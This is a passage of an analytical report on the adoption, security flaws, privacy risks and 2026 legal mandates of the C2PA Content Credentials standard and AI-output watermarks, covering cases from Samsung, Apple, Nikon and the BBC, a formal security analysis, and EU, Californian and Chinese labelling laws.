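Samsung's Galaxy S25 signed only AI-edited photos when it launched in early 2025. The phone already had the keys and software to write manifests, so Samsung could probably have signed ordinary photos too, although it would have had to protect each picture from the sensor to the signature. Google did this on the Pixel 10 that September, and the Chinese phone maker Vivo followed in October.

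There is no evidence that Samsung had promised to sign every photo, and PetaPixel quotes no explanation from the company. PetaPixel blames the Content Authenticity Initiative as much as Samsung, accusing the initiative of failing to guide its members and of shifting its marketing towards proving that pictures are AI-made. If that is right, Samsung did roughly what the standard's promoters were advertising at the time. Samsung adopted the standard narrowly, and "defection" is too strong a word for that.

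Apple stayed out of C2PA and recorded AI edits in its own photo metadata, which 9to5Mac described in 2024 as "going its own way." iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an opt-in camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro.

*Apple Reference Image* (Apple, 2026) explains the design. The camera sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system can access them. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the shot, so the picture must have been taken between the last timestamp before the shot and the one after it. Apple's cloud servers then turn the signed data into a viewable photograph, which the company says even it cannot see. Apple can revoke a fraudulent picture without exposing the photographer.

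Apple justifies its separate scheme by arguing that systems based on C2PA attach their record after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. It also argues that these systems can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person. This is the most specific explanation any company gave in these eight cases, and Apple's design does address both criticisms. The design still has gaps, though. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) collects developers' objections, including that someone could photograph a screen and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

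Apple's reasons justify signing at the sensor better than they justify creating its own format. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes a Sony system that combines C2PA signatures with 3D depth data, which can help show that the camera photographed a real scene. Apple's servers could presumably also add a C2PA manifest to the finished photograph without identifying the phone. A separate scheme also means news sites and platforms have another kind of signature to support.

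Sony's free C2PA certificates can sign any file, so they don't prove on their own that a Sony camera took the picture. To prove that, a newsroom also needs Sony's proprietary signature, which it can check only on Sony's cloud service. Canon's trust list is also private, while Leica's certificates come from C2PA's frozen interim list.

Camera makers told PetaPixel in 2025 that they were still debating how to introduce the standard together. Several were waiting for news publishers to adopt it, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. This was a believable reason for delay because C2PA had not yet launched its conformance program. It is weaker now because the makers could put their cameras through the same tests that phones have passed. Private lists also give a manufacturer a reason not to hurry, since customers who need to check its pictures have to use its service.

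### Nikon and the BBC

Nikon is the clearest case of inability. In August 2025 it delivered the signing feature it had announced for the Z6III, but the feature wasn't secure, and Nikon had to withdraw it to protect the scheme. An adoption count would show the withdrawal as a step backwards, but leaving bad certificates in use would have been much worse.

Inability becomes a weaker excuse the longer it lasts. More than a year later, no Nikon camera had passed C2PA's conformance tests. A company in this position should publish a date for the repair and let outsiders test it. Otherwise, it will gradually become impossible to tell whether the company is unable to make the repair or has lost interest.

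The BBC's trouble was partly editorial. On 4 March 2024 BBC Verify, its fact-checking service, launched a feature that used Content Credentials to show where its news media came from. Independent analysts found that one featured video, of gang violence in Haiti, had recycled gunfire dubbed over the footage. Within 48 hours the BBC had published three altered versions of the video and removed the earlier manifests. On 28 March it muted the passage and published a correction acknowledging the misleading audio. It then halted the wider rollout and described the feature as a pilot.

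The standard can't stop a newsroom from signing misleading footage, so we can infer little from the original mistake about the BBC's commitment to it. Removing the manifests is harder to excuse. The standard lets a publisher list the old file as an ingredient of the new one, and readers would want to see a correction in a file's history. The BBC had helped to found C2PA and had just signed the video, so it could probably have kept that record. Scaling back to a pilot was a reasonable response to a failed launch, provided the pilot has an end date and someone publishes the results.

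### Generators and users outside the scheme

Some actors can't defect because they never promised anything. For example, a company that runs an AI image app and has joined no coalition has no obligations to C2PA. Some such companies adopt Content Credentials anyway, but a voluntary scheme can't make the rest do so.

Images from open-weight models are harder to mark reliably. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer can supply code that marks each image, but this code usually runs as a separate step after the model has made the image, and a user can delete it. In the count of 50 image generators, the Stability AI images without a detectable mark came from models run outside the company's own site.

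Content Credentials suit these models particularly badly. Software needs a private key to sign a manifest, and a developer who included its key with the weights would let anyone sign anything in its name. Black Forest Labs, for example, attaches Content Credentials to images from its hosted service, but has no safe way to sign images that people make by running its downloadable models on their own computers. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, which is harder to switch off, but a skilled user can retrain the model to remove it.

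When Google joined C2PA in 2024, The Decoder pointed to open-source generators that don't use the standard and concluded that it hinders fakes but doesn't protect against them. Brookings considers identifying most AI content, mainly from popular models, a realistic aim for watermarks, but expects them to be of limited use where the stakes are high. Even if every C2PA member behaved perfectly, forgers could still use a model that adds no mark.

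### Remedies, and what a mandate could reach

| Case | Type of failure | Remedy | Could a mandate reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Withdrawal, then partial return | Public notice and reasons when a member leaves; regular upload tests | Yes, with a duty on platforms |
| Meta | Broken promise, later largely repaired | Dated promises for each product; a penalty for missing them | Yes |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Holding back | A rule that binds competitors at the same time | Yes, as in the EU |
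| Samsung | Narrow adoption | Clearer guidance from C2PA; demand from buyers | Only one that covers cameras as well as AI output |
| Apple | Rival scheme | A shared way to check both kinds of signature | Partly, by requiring marks that others can read |
| Sony, Canon, Leica | Delay while others wait | A common deadline for passing conformance tests | Yes, if it covers cameras |
| Nikon | Inability | Repair and outside testing before relaunch | Not the flaw itself, but it could require testing |
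| BBC Verify | Editorial error, lost history, retreat | Keep old manifests when correcting; publish the pilot's results | Hardly |
| Generators that never joined | Outside the scheme | Legal duties; pressure from app stores and hosts | Yes, where the company has something to lose |
| Users of open-weight models | Outside anyone's control | Marks trained into the weights; detection by platforms | Developers and hosts, but rarely the user |

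A mandate works best on companies that could comply but choose not to, and on those waiting for each other, because it gives all of them the same deadline. But it has to require the specific step that companies are failing to take. A duty to mark AI output would not stop a platform from ignoring other companies' manifests, or make phone makers sign real photographs.

If companies haven't adopted a standard because they lack a method that works, a mandate may produce a mark that satisfies the law but doesn't reliably show where content came from. OpenAI's text watermark comes close to this, since a student can defeat it most of the time by changing one word in four. A regulator should therefore find out what the best available method can do before requiring it, and ask for published detection rates along with the mark.

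## Checking whether the standard is sound enough to require

A company that holds back from a weak standard may be right to do so. Before blaming it or asking for a law, an assessor should check whether the standard is as secure as claimed, whether its signals are consistent, whom it can expose, and who can't afford to take part. C2PA's standard is sound enough for routine labelling of AI content, but not yet for treating a credential as proof of when or where something happened.

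### What the formal analysis found

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside test of C2PA and the first formal analysis of its security. In a formal analysis, researchers model exactly what each party sends to the others, assume an attacker who can alter messages but can't break the cryptography, and search the model for cases in which honest parties end up believing different things.

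Golaszewski and colleagues modelled C2PA's core protocols, including how C2PA combines its signatures with an older internet standard for timestamps. They also examined version 2.2 of the specification, several checking tools and the first rules of the conformance program. C2PA claims only two security goals, and the researchers added three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

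| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools detect changes to the credentials | Yes | Tools may accept signatures from keys known to be compromised |
| Tools detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | Same problem |
| The signing device and the checking tool agree on the time | No | Someone can replace the timestamp without detection |
| Conforming tools agree with each other | No | They sometimes give opposite results |
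| Tools detect changes to any part of the file | No | Some parts lie outside the protection |

The paper concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five. This is fair as a worst case, but tools can still detect changes to the protected parts of a file if nobody has compromised the signer's key. C2PA fails its own two goals because of its rules on revocation, in which an issuer cancels a certificate after someone steals or misuses the key. Checking for revoked certificates is optional, so a tool can conform and still accept a signature it should reject. The researchers demonstrated this with an AI image signed by a Nikon camera, whose certificates Nikon had revoked months earlier. One conforming tool accepted the signature as valid, another rejected it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

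An attacker can falsify the displayed date or location without stealing a key. The signature doesn't cover the trusted timestamp, so a tool can display a replaced date without warning. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put GPS coordinates in an unprotected part of the file, and a conforming tool displayed a false location the researchers had inserted. C2PA never claimed to protect every part of a file, but someone who sees a place name beside a valid signature will reasonably assume that the signature covers it.

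The team expected to find flaws. Most of its members work at UMBC, which notes that Krawetz has been evaluating C2PA since 2021 (UMBC, 2026). UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* page also listed earlier reports of vulnerabilities before the modelling began. This is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but others can repeat the tests on the checking tools.

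C2PA does not seem to have answered Golaszewski and colleagues' paper point by point. Its general defence is that certificate-based trust has worked for decades (C2PA, 2025). Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is well tested, but object to how C2PA combined the pieces. A better reply is that C2PA has started to fix the problems. Both the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

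Supporters also point to the conformance program, which the Content Authenticity Initiative says ensures that products implement the standard "correctly and with full compatibility". But two conforming tools gave opposite answers, which is strong evidence against this. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the program sets no security requirements for checking tools and certifies products without examining their source code or behavior. Until C2PA adds independent audits, a pass mainly shows that a company has described its product in the required way.

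### What courts and newsrooms can rely on

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Suppose someone offers a court a credentialed photograph of a road accident. The parties are likely to dispute when and where it was taken, and the credential may not protect either fact. The two sides' experts could also get different answers from each other, even if both used conforming tools.

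By the time of the trial, the file may no longer verify. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and the paper gives 25 months for some financial records. Long-term archives depend on trusted timestamps, which exist partly so that signatures can be verified after their certificates expire, and which are one of the weakest parts of the design. A court could still consider a credential alongside the original file and the photographer's testimony.

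For journalism, the warning is too broad. A broadcaster that signs its own report is mainly telling viewers who issued it, and a wrong timestamp does limited damage. EBU (2025) is much more favourable, and describes C2PA as becoming a cornerstone of verifiable provenance, with uses in journalism and fact-checking. That view is reasonable for material a newsroom publishes, but when strangers send in pictures, the newsroom should keep the original file, run more than one checking tool, save the results that day, and still call the photographer.

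### The cost of overselling credentials

C2PA's publicity makes such caution less likely. In its FAQs, C2PA calls forging a credential "an infeasible task" because a forger would have to defeat modern cryptography. But the Nikon camera signed an AI image without anyone breaking cryptography. C2PA is more careful in its security documentation, where it says that the design aims to prevent unauthorised tampering and does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely.

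Overconfidence in credentials can make a newsroom worse at catching fakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake, and that its manual checks catch 80% of the fakes. Ten get through. Now suppose that 200 of the pictures have credentials and editors stop checking those, which saves a fifth of the checking work. If two fakes are among the 200, about 12 get through (2 + 20% of 48). But forgers can learn that pictures with credentials go unchecked. If they adapt and ten of the fakes have credentials, 18 get through.

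### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Tools usually check manifests and watermarks separately, though companies often present them as two layers of the same defence. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed that an image can pass both checks even when its manifest and watermark contradict each other. They generated 500 images with an open AI model, added an invisible watermark made by Meta, and attached to copies of each image either a manifest disclosing that AI had made the picture or one mentioning only a human edit.

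Both manifests had valid signatures, and the watermark identified every copy as AI-made. The researchers ran both copies of one image through the public Content Credentials checking tool. It labelled the copy with the honest manifest as AI-generated and the other as edited by a human, because it did not check for the watermark. The tool also showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised, since the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect a trusted certificate would remove the warning, but they didn't test this.

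Nemecek and colleagues argue that the specification lets signers leave out the AI origin, but C2PA's implementation guidance requires software to state the type of source when it records that it created something. That requirement did not apply to the misleading manifest, which recorded an edit instead. Editing software isn't required to check the images it opens for watermarks, so a manifest can also contradict a watermark innocently, for example when a designer retouches an AI image that has lost its original manifest.

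The proposed remedy is to read both signals and flag any disagreement. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including copies that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The perfect score is less impressive because the test was easy. The watermark holds 256 bits, and an unmarked image matches about 128 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of √256 / 2 = 8. The detector required 192 matches, eight standard deviations above chance, and even the worst-damaged marked image matched about 90% of the bits. The task would be much harder with a weaker watermark or if someone tried to remove it.

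All the test images were also AI-made, so the study can't show how often a joint check would wrongly flag a real photograph, such as one whose owner used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust.

### Which results the public should see

Microsoft's review of the field, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file had a valid manifest that matched it or a watermark led to a stored manifest that matched it. These figures count combinations, not files, and the review predicts that most files will give no usable result until credentials are more common.

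Even high confidence means only that the file and the signer's statements haven't changed since signing. Whether the statements were accurate depends partly on where they were signed. A company can protect its own servers well, but the owner of an ordinary PC controls every program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones offer better protection, and cameras need secure hardware. C2PA now records security levels in certificates, but in January 2026 it had no guidance on showing them to viewers.

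The review also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that a crude tool labels the whole picture AI-generated. Microsoft's answer is to show viewers where the edit was and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. That would prevent many false matches, but under the review's procedure, a tool that finds a valid, matching manifest doesn't need to look for a watermark. If the signer were trusted, the tool would miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues found. Nemecek and colleagues have the better argument, since there is little downside to comparing the two signals when a tool can already read both. If they conflict, the tool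 should report the conflict without deciding which signal is correct.

Replacing provenance with AI detectors would not solve the problem. In its review, Microsoft guesses that its own detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and cites research in which attacks left some detectors catching less than 30% of AI-generated content.

### Whom the record can expose

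C2PA removed references to people from its core standard in January 2024. A month later, a separate group began writing an identity extension. In a report published by the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon describe how the extension lets a service gather a creator's verified identities, such as a social media account or a driving licence, and attach them to a file. C2PA replies that such extensions are for communities in which "the risks of disclosing creator identity are well-understood".

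The human rights group WITNESS gives a good reason to doubt that everyone will understand provenance settings. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a hypothetical scenario from WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that her distributors require, and enters her name when she installs it. By default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the off switch is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she anonymously sends a press freedom group footage of a labour dispute, her name goes with it, and this could happen without anyone breaking the standard.

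A file can expose its maker without containing a name. WITNESS warns that a government could combine times, places and device identifiers from months of published work to map an activist photographer's movements. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that anyone can also link pictures signed with the same certificate. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new certificate for each picture, although the issuer can still recognise every certificate. Paquin, who also worked on Microsoft's review, built a prototype that proves a trusted certificate signed a file without revealing which one, but current checking tools can't read the result.

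Creators can remove some information from a manifest, such as location, but not the list of editing actions. The manifest also shows that they removed something. C2PA's harms assessment warns that an earlier version may survive in an online repository. Backup copies help preserve credentials when a platform strips metadata, but they also make it harder for a frightened source to withdraw information.

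The assessment also acknowledges that governments could use certificates tied to national identity to persecute journalists. C2PA deserves credit for publishing this. Its guidance tells product makers to get creators' consent, but C2PA can't force them to comply. WITNESS points out that a government could require journalists to register their identity before they get credentials, without any change to the specification.

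The standard could protect privacy better without becoming less secure. C2PA made revocation checks optional because the only method it permits, looking up a certificate online, can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA currently forbids. A tool could consult such a list without revealing which picture it was checking. They also propose extra signatures so that people can remove a location without leaving that part of the file unprotected. WITNESS supports provenance with safeguards, and its *Trustworthy by Design* post calls for systems that authenticate content and protect the people who document events.

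### Who can get a trusted signature

The specification is free, but a trusted signature can cost money because certification authorities set their own fees for certificates. DigiCert (2026), which sells these certificates, warns customers that free code alone won't qualify a product for one.

SSL.com, another seller, offers qualifying products a basic certificate free for a year, with up to 10,000 timestamps. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove concedes that stricter rules could otherwise shut out small teams. The offer helps, but if every picture needs a timestamp, a camera app with 1,000 users will run out after ten pictures per user. For newsrooms, the certificate may be the smaller expense. Pennington (2025) quotes Tami Hoffman of the British news producer ITN as saying that C2PA would need "a lot of upfront resource" for hardware, and more to build it into the whole newsroom's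 workflow.

Large companies also control the final decisions. Any member can help draft the specification, but Kaye and Dixon note that only steering committee members can approve the published version. The $27,000 fee is a serious obstacle for a small charity, but the need for an invitation may be a bigger one. Outsiders can still have influence without a seat, as WITNESS did when it contributed to C2PA's harms assessment. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) concludes that standards bodies should build civil society participation into their governance, which seems right when laws may come to depend on the standards.

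Exclusion does the most harm if people start to distrust unsigned media. A witness to police violence may have a cheap phone, no internet connection or a good reason to stay anonymous. In its review, Microsoft asks the industry to prevent people from discrediting genuine footage that has no credentials.

### What the standard can bear now

| Use | Ready? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling output from cooperating AI generators | Yes | The company knows AI made the file and can sign it on protected servers |
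| Tracking edits within one organisation | Yes | It controls the tools and has other records to compare |
| Publishers signing their own work | Yes | The signature shows who issued it, though not that it is true |
| Checking pictures from strangers | As a lead only | The date, the location and the signer's statements may be wrong |
| Legal evidence | Not on its own | Tools can disagree, and important facts may lack protection |
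| Long-term archives | Not yet | Some files stop verifying within months |
| Treating unsigned media as suspect | No | Many honest people can't sign, or would be in danger if they did |
| Requiring creators to identify themselves | No | It could expose sources and journalists |

These flaws give platforms little excuse for ignoring AI marks. A replaceable timestamp hardly matters when a platform only needs to know whether a generator declared its own output, and few people would forge a declaration that their own picture is AI-generated. Some would forge one to discredit a real photograph, so platforms still need a way to correct labels. A news agency has a much better reason to refuse credentials as proof of an eyewitness picture, and an assessor shouldn't count that refusal as defection.

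A law could therefore reasonably require generators to mark their output and platforms to preserve the marks. Before a law gives credentials special weight as evidence, C2PA should require revocation checks, protect dates and locations, and let independent auditors test the tools. A law that covers cameras should leave signing optional and keep the photographer's name out of the file by default.

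## Judging what laws changed

The laws that took effect in 2026 probably caused much of that year's jump in generators adding Content Credentials, and almost certainly caused the largest AI companies to mark text. They have had less effect on the labels that viewers see. The EU and Californian duties that began in August fall mainly on companies that run generators. Neither jurisdiction directly requires platforms to keep other companies' marks until a Californian rule takes effect in January 2027.

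### Duties, dates and penalties

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use generators | Visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 | Same |
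| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU | Reduce serious risks, for example by labelling deepfakes | Before 2026 | None for a missing label alone |
| California AI Transparency Act | Companies with generators open to the public in the state | Add a hidden disclosure to images, video and audio; offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
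| Same | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect and show provenance data; not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 | Same |
| Same | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed the maker, model and time by default, with a choice for the user | New devices from 1 January 2028 | Same |
| China's labelling rules | Generators and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden metadata; check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 | Set by other Chinese laws |

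Article 50 reaches companies outside Europe if they sell in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exemptions, including source code, very short outputs and standard editing. Under the same guidance, the Act doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media. An advertising agency that posts the same video must visibly disclose that it's a deepfake, and can't rely on the generator's hidden mark for this.

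The four-month grace period covers only the marking duty. It came in an amending law that the EU published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), only nine days before the original deadline. Nobody has to go back and mark content from before August.

Companies that don't sign the transparency code must justify their own methods and may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. The code has one section for providers and one for deployers, who use AI systems professionally. An organisation must accept every commitment in a section it signs. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers promise to mark content, offer a way to detect the marks, test both before release and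 document what they did.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November. Of those 266, 103 signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 signed both. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Suno and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, have not signed that section, although Adobe co-founded C2PA and Amazon sits on its steering committee. The law does not require companies to sign. The total also has the same weakness as C2PA's membership figures, since the provider section includes Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, whose signatures have little bearing on the images people see online.

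For platforms, the EU relies mainly on the Digital Services Act, which lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes as one way to reduce risk. Rijsbosch and colleagues call this a clear expectation rather than a direct obligation. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend labels that stay on content when users reshare it, but a platform could still argue that it controls the risk another way.

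California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) is more specific. It requires large platforms to let users inspect provenance data and forbids them from knowingly removing it when keeping it is technically feasible. From the date these platform rules begin, sites that host downloadable generators may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required hidden disclosures. This could cover some open-weight models that other rules miss, but not copies users already have.

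California's penalty may be too small to matter to a large company. At $5,000 a day, one violation that lasts a year would cost about $1.8 million. The EU maximum for a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion. California's figure would grow quickly if a court treated every stripped file as a separate violation, but the bill does not settle how to count violations.

China's rules go further than the EU's because they also require platforms to check for hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. Public compliance figures are scarce, and counting Content Credentials would not measure compliance because China has its own metadata standard. Kling's files in the September upload test carried other metadata but no Content Credentials, so such a count would have listed them as unmarked even though Kling may well have been following the Chinese rules at the time.

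### A jump in the second half of 2026

If laws led companies to mark content, more companies should have started near the legal deadlines. The start dates of the 29 generation services known to attach Content Credentials allow a rough test. Volunteers compiled these dates from announcements, documentation and signed files.

| Period | Services that started | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March to December 2023 | 4 | 0.4 |
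| 2024 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0.25 |
| January to June 2026 | 2 | 0.3 |
| July to 2 December 2026 | 14 | 2.8 |

Fifteen services started in the 40 months before July 2026. At that pace, about two would have started in the next five months, but 14 did. Adoption was also slowing before the law applied. Most of the well-known services had joined by the end of 2024, and few others were joining.

The new starts also cluster around the deadlines. One service started in July, four in August, four in September, none in October and three in November. The last two, HeyGen and Mistral's Vibe, have entries dated 2 December, the day the grace period ended.

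Only three of the 14 services belong to companies (Anthropic, Meta and Mistral) that had signed the provider section of the code by mid-November. If the law caused the jump, it mostly did so without the code. This makes sense, because a company that doesn't sign still has to mark its output.

The EU and Californian laws both began to apply on 2 August, so their influence on images and video can't be separated by date. The laws also influenced each other. In the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules credit the Californian law with an "instrumental role" in shaping them.

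### Costs, newcomers and record-keeping

Lower costs are a more reasonable rival explanation for watermarks than for Content Credentials, because Google shares its SynthID watermark with other AI companies (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). These 29 services are on the list because they attach Content Credentials. The code for those had been free for years, and nothing obvious made signing a file much cheaper in July 2026.

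C2PA's conformance program doesn't explain the jump either. Of the 14 late starters, only HeyGen had passed the tests by early December. The others were signing files without the certificate that conforming software needs to trust those files. We would expect this from companies that wanted a legally acceptable mark quickly, although some may have been waiting to be tested.

There were also more generators in 2026 than in 2023, so more could start. This accounts for new products such as Meta's agent Muse, but several of the 14 had existed for years. Kling is the most useful case because it was an established product that changed between the start of the law and the end of the grace period. An outside test found no Content Credentials in its files on 21 September, and the company added them by November.

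The poor record of start dates is a bigger problem. For six of the 14, the date comes from a signed image that someone posted, an outsider's test or another company's documentation. Those services may have been signing files for months before anyone noticed. HeyGen's date comes from its entry on C2PA's list of conforming products, so HeyGen may also have started earlier. Mistral must have used Content Credentials before its December date, because its assistant Le Chat already attached them in the 2025 count of 50 generators.

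Removing all eight doubtful cases leaves six starts in five months, still three times the earlier pace. This correction is strict, since some of the eight probably did start on the listed dates. The increase looks real, but a factor of three is safer to quote than a factor of seven.

Anticipation works in the opposite direction. Companies that began marking in 2024 may already have been preparing for the AI Act, in which case comparing starts before and after August 2026 misses part of the law's effect. Companies tend to describe their work differently. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the signature as a continuation of work Meta announced in February 2024. Both accounts can be true, but start dates can't distinguish preparation for a law from work on the election promises companies made in the same months.

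### Text, where the EU law stands apart

Text gives a cleaner test because California's marking duties cover only images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. A company that started marking text in Europe and America in August 2026 was doing something the EU required but California did not.

Anthropic writes in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it is adding the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act". The method is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word, and software normally picks between them with a random number. Anthropic's software instead derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

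A simplified example shows how length and editing affect detection. Suppose a passage contains 20 places where either of two words would do, and Claude picks the word the key favors every time. Human text would match all 20 by chance about once in a million passages. If someone rewrites half of those places, about 15 will still match, and about 2% of human passages would have at least 15 matches by chance. A university that used 15 matches as its threshold would wrongly flag about 200 of every 10,000 honest essays. The detector has more word choices to examine in a longer passage and fewer in a list of facts.

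The mark is also weaker evidence of authorship than people may assume. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that text can carry the mark when Claude only translated or formatted a person's writing. Anthropic adds that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own word choices for the mark to be detected.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August. The marks on six of the older models may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Anthropic had until the end of the grace period to mark the older models, so its work on them fits the legal timetable well.

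A company might blame a law for a feature that its customers dislike, so its stated reason isn't conclusive. But OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the law was the cause, since it switched on text marking for ordinary ChatGPT users only in the EU. Anthropic's behaviour is weaker evidence because it marks text worldwide. It does so because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region, which shows how a European duty can change what an American user gets.

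### What the laws left undone

A hidden mark is useful only to people who can detect it. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under California's original law. The companies were Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia, TikTok and the maker of Grok. Indicator found dedicated tools at only six, and most of those tools missed some of their own company's images.

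Indicator says the seven missing detectors appear to breach current law. That is fair for California, which gave no grace period. It is less clear for the EU, where systems already on the market had until 2 December to become detectable. Repeating the test after that date would give much stronger evidence of whether companies are ignoring the duty.

Even 13 working detectors would be awkward to use, because each generally recognises only its own company's marks. Someone with a suspicious image may have to try them all. If each tool wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs, and their errors were independent, using all 13 would wrongly flag about 12% (1 − 0.99¹³). A shared detector would be easier to use, and its operator could set one overall error rate.

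Anthropic lets anyone check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can use its text-watermark detector. Restricting access may make it harder for people to edit a text repeatedly until the watermark disappears. It also means that a student accused of using Claude can't run the detector themselves.

Labels remained patchy after August, as the September upload test showed. Article 50 requires generators to add marks but doesn't require platforms to read them. Its exemption for personal use also leaves out many of the people who post deepfakes. The law therefore put more marks into files without giving platforms much more reason to show them, a gap that California's platform duty should address.

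An assessor can prepare for that duty by running an upload test before 1 January 2027 and repeating it with the same files a few months later. The September test used 17 files on most platforms, which is too few. If a platform went from keeping marks on 60% of files to 80%, the increase would be only about 1.3 times the standard error with 17 files in each round, and could easily be luck. With 100 files in each round, it would be about 3.2 times. Including a few platforms below California's threshold of 2 million users would help show whether the law or some wider change caused the increase.

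Enforcement also started slowly. National authorities handle most enforcement of Article 50, and the EU's AI Office handles only certain cases, such as systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Poland's enforcement office, reportedly the first of its kind in the EU, opened on 28 October, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. On 2 December the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection. Companies that acted in August were responding more to the prospect of fines than to actual fines.

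### Objections to mandates

American companies can object that a disclosure law forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has made this argument against a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge sided with California in March. Lawfare notes that the judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win as the case develops. The case is now on appeal.

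A broad ruling for the company could threaten almost any disclosure law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, supports California and argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. This argument seems even stronger for hidden marks than for training-data disclosures, because "our system made this file" is short, factual and reveals no trade secret. Compulsory visible labels on satire would be harder to defend. The EU allows for this by letting deepfakes in obviously artistic or satirical works be disclosed in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

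The privacy objection to a mandate is that it could extend the standard's existing risks to people who never chose to use it. Masnick also worries that a label for any use of AI groups deceptive content with the work of disabled people and second-language writers who use AI. WITNESS, whose report he discusses, thinks the near-term danger is more likely to come from well-meaning regulators who don't understand the technology than from hostile ones.

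The new laws address part of this. California's original act required providers to keep personal provenance data out of their detectors' results, and Anthropic's text watermark carries no information about the user. A later Californian bill, SB 1000, delays the duties for systems designed mainly as assistive technology, according to CalMatters. The rule for cameras and phones is more troubling. It calls for a record of the device and time, though not the owner's name. Users can turn the record off, but it is on by default, so a frightened witness would have to know about the setting before filming.

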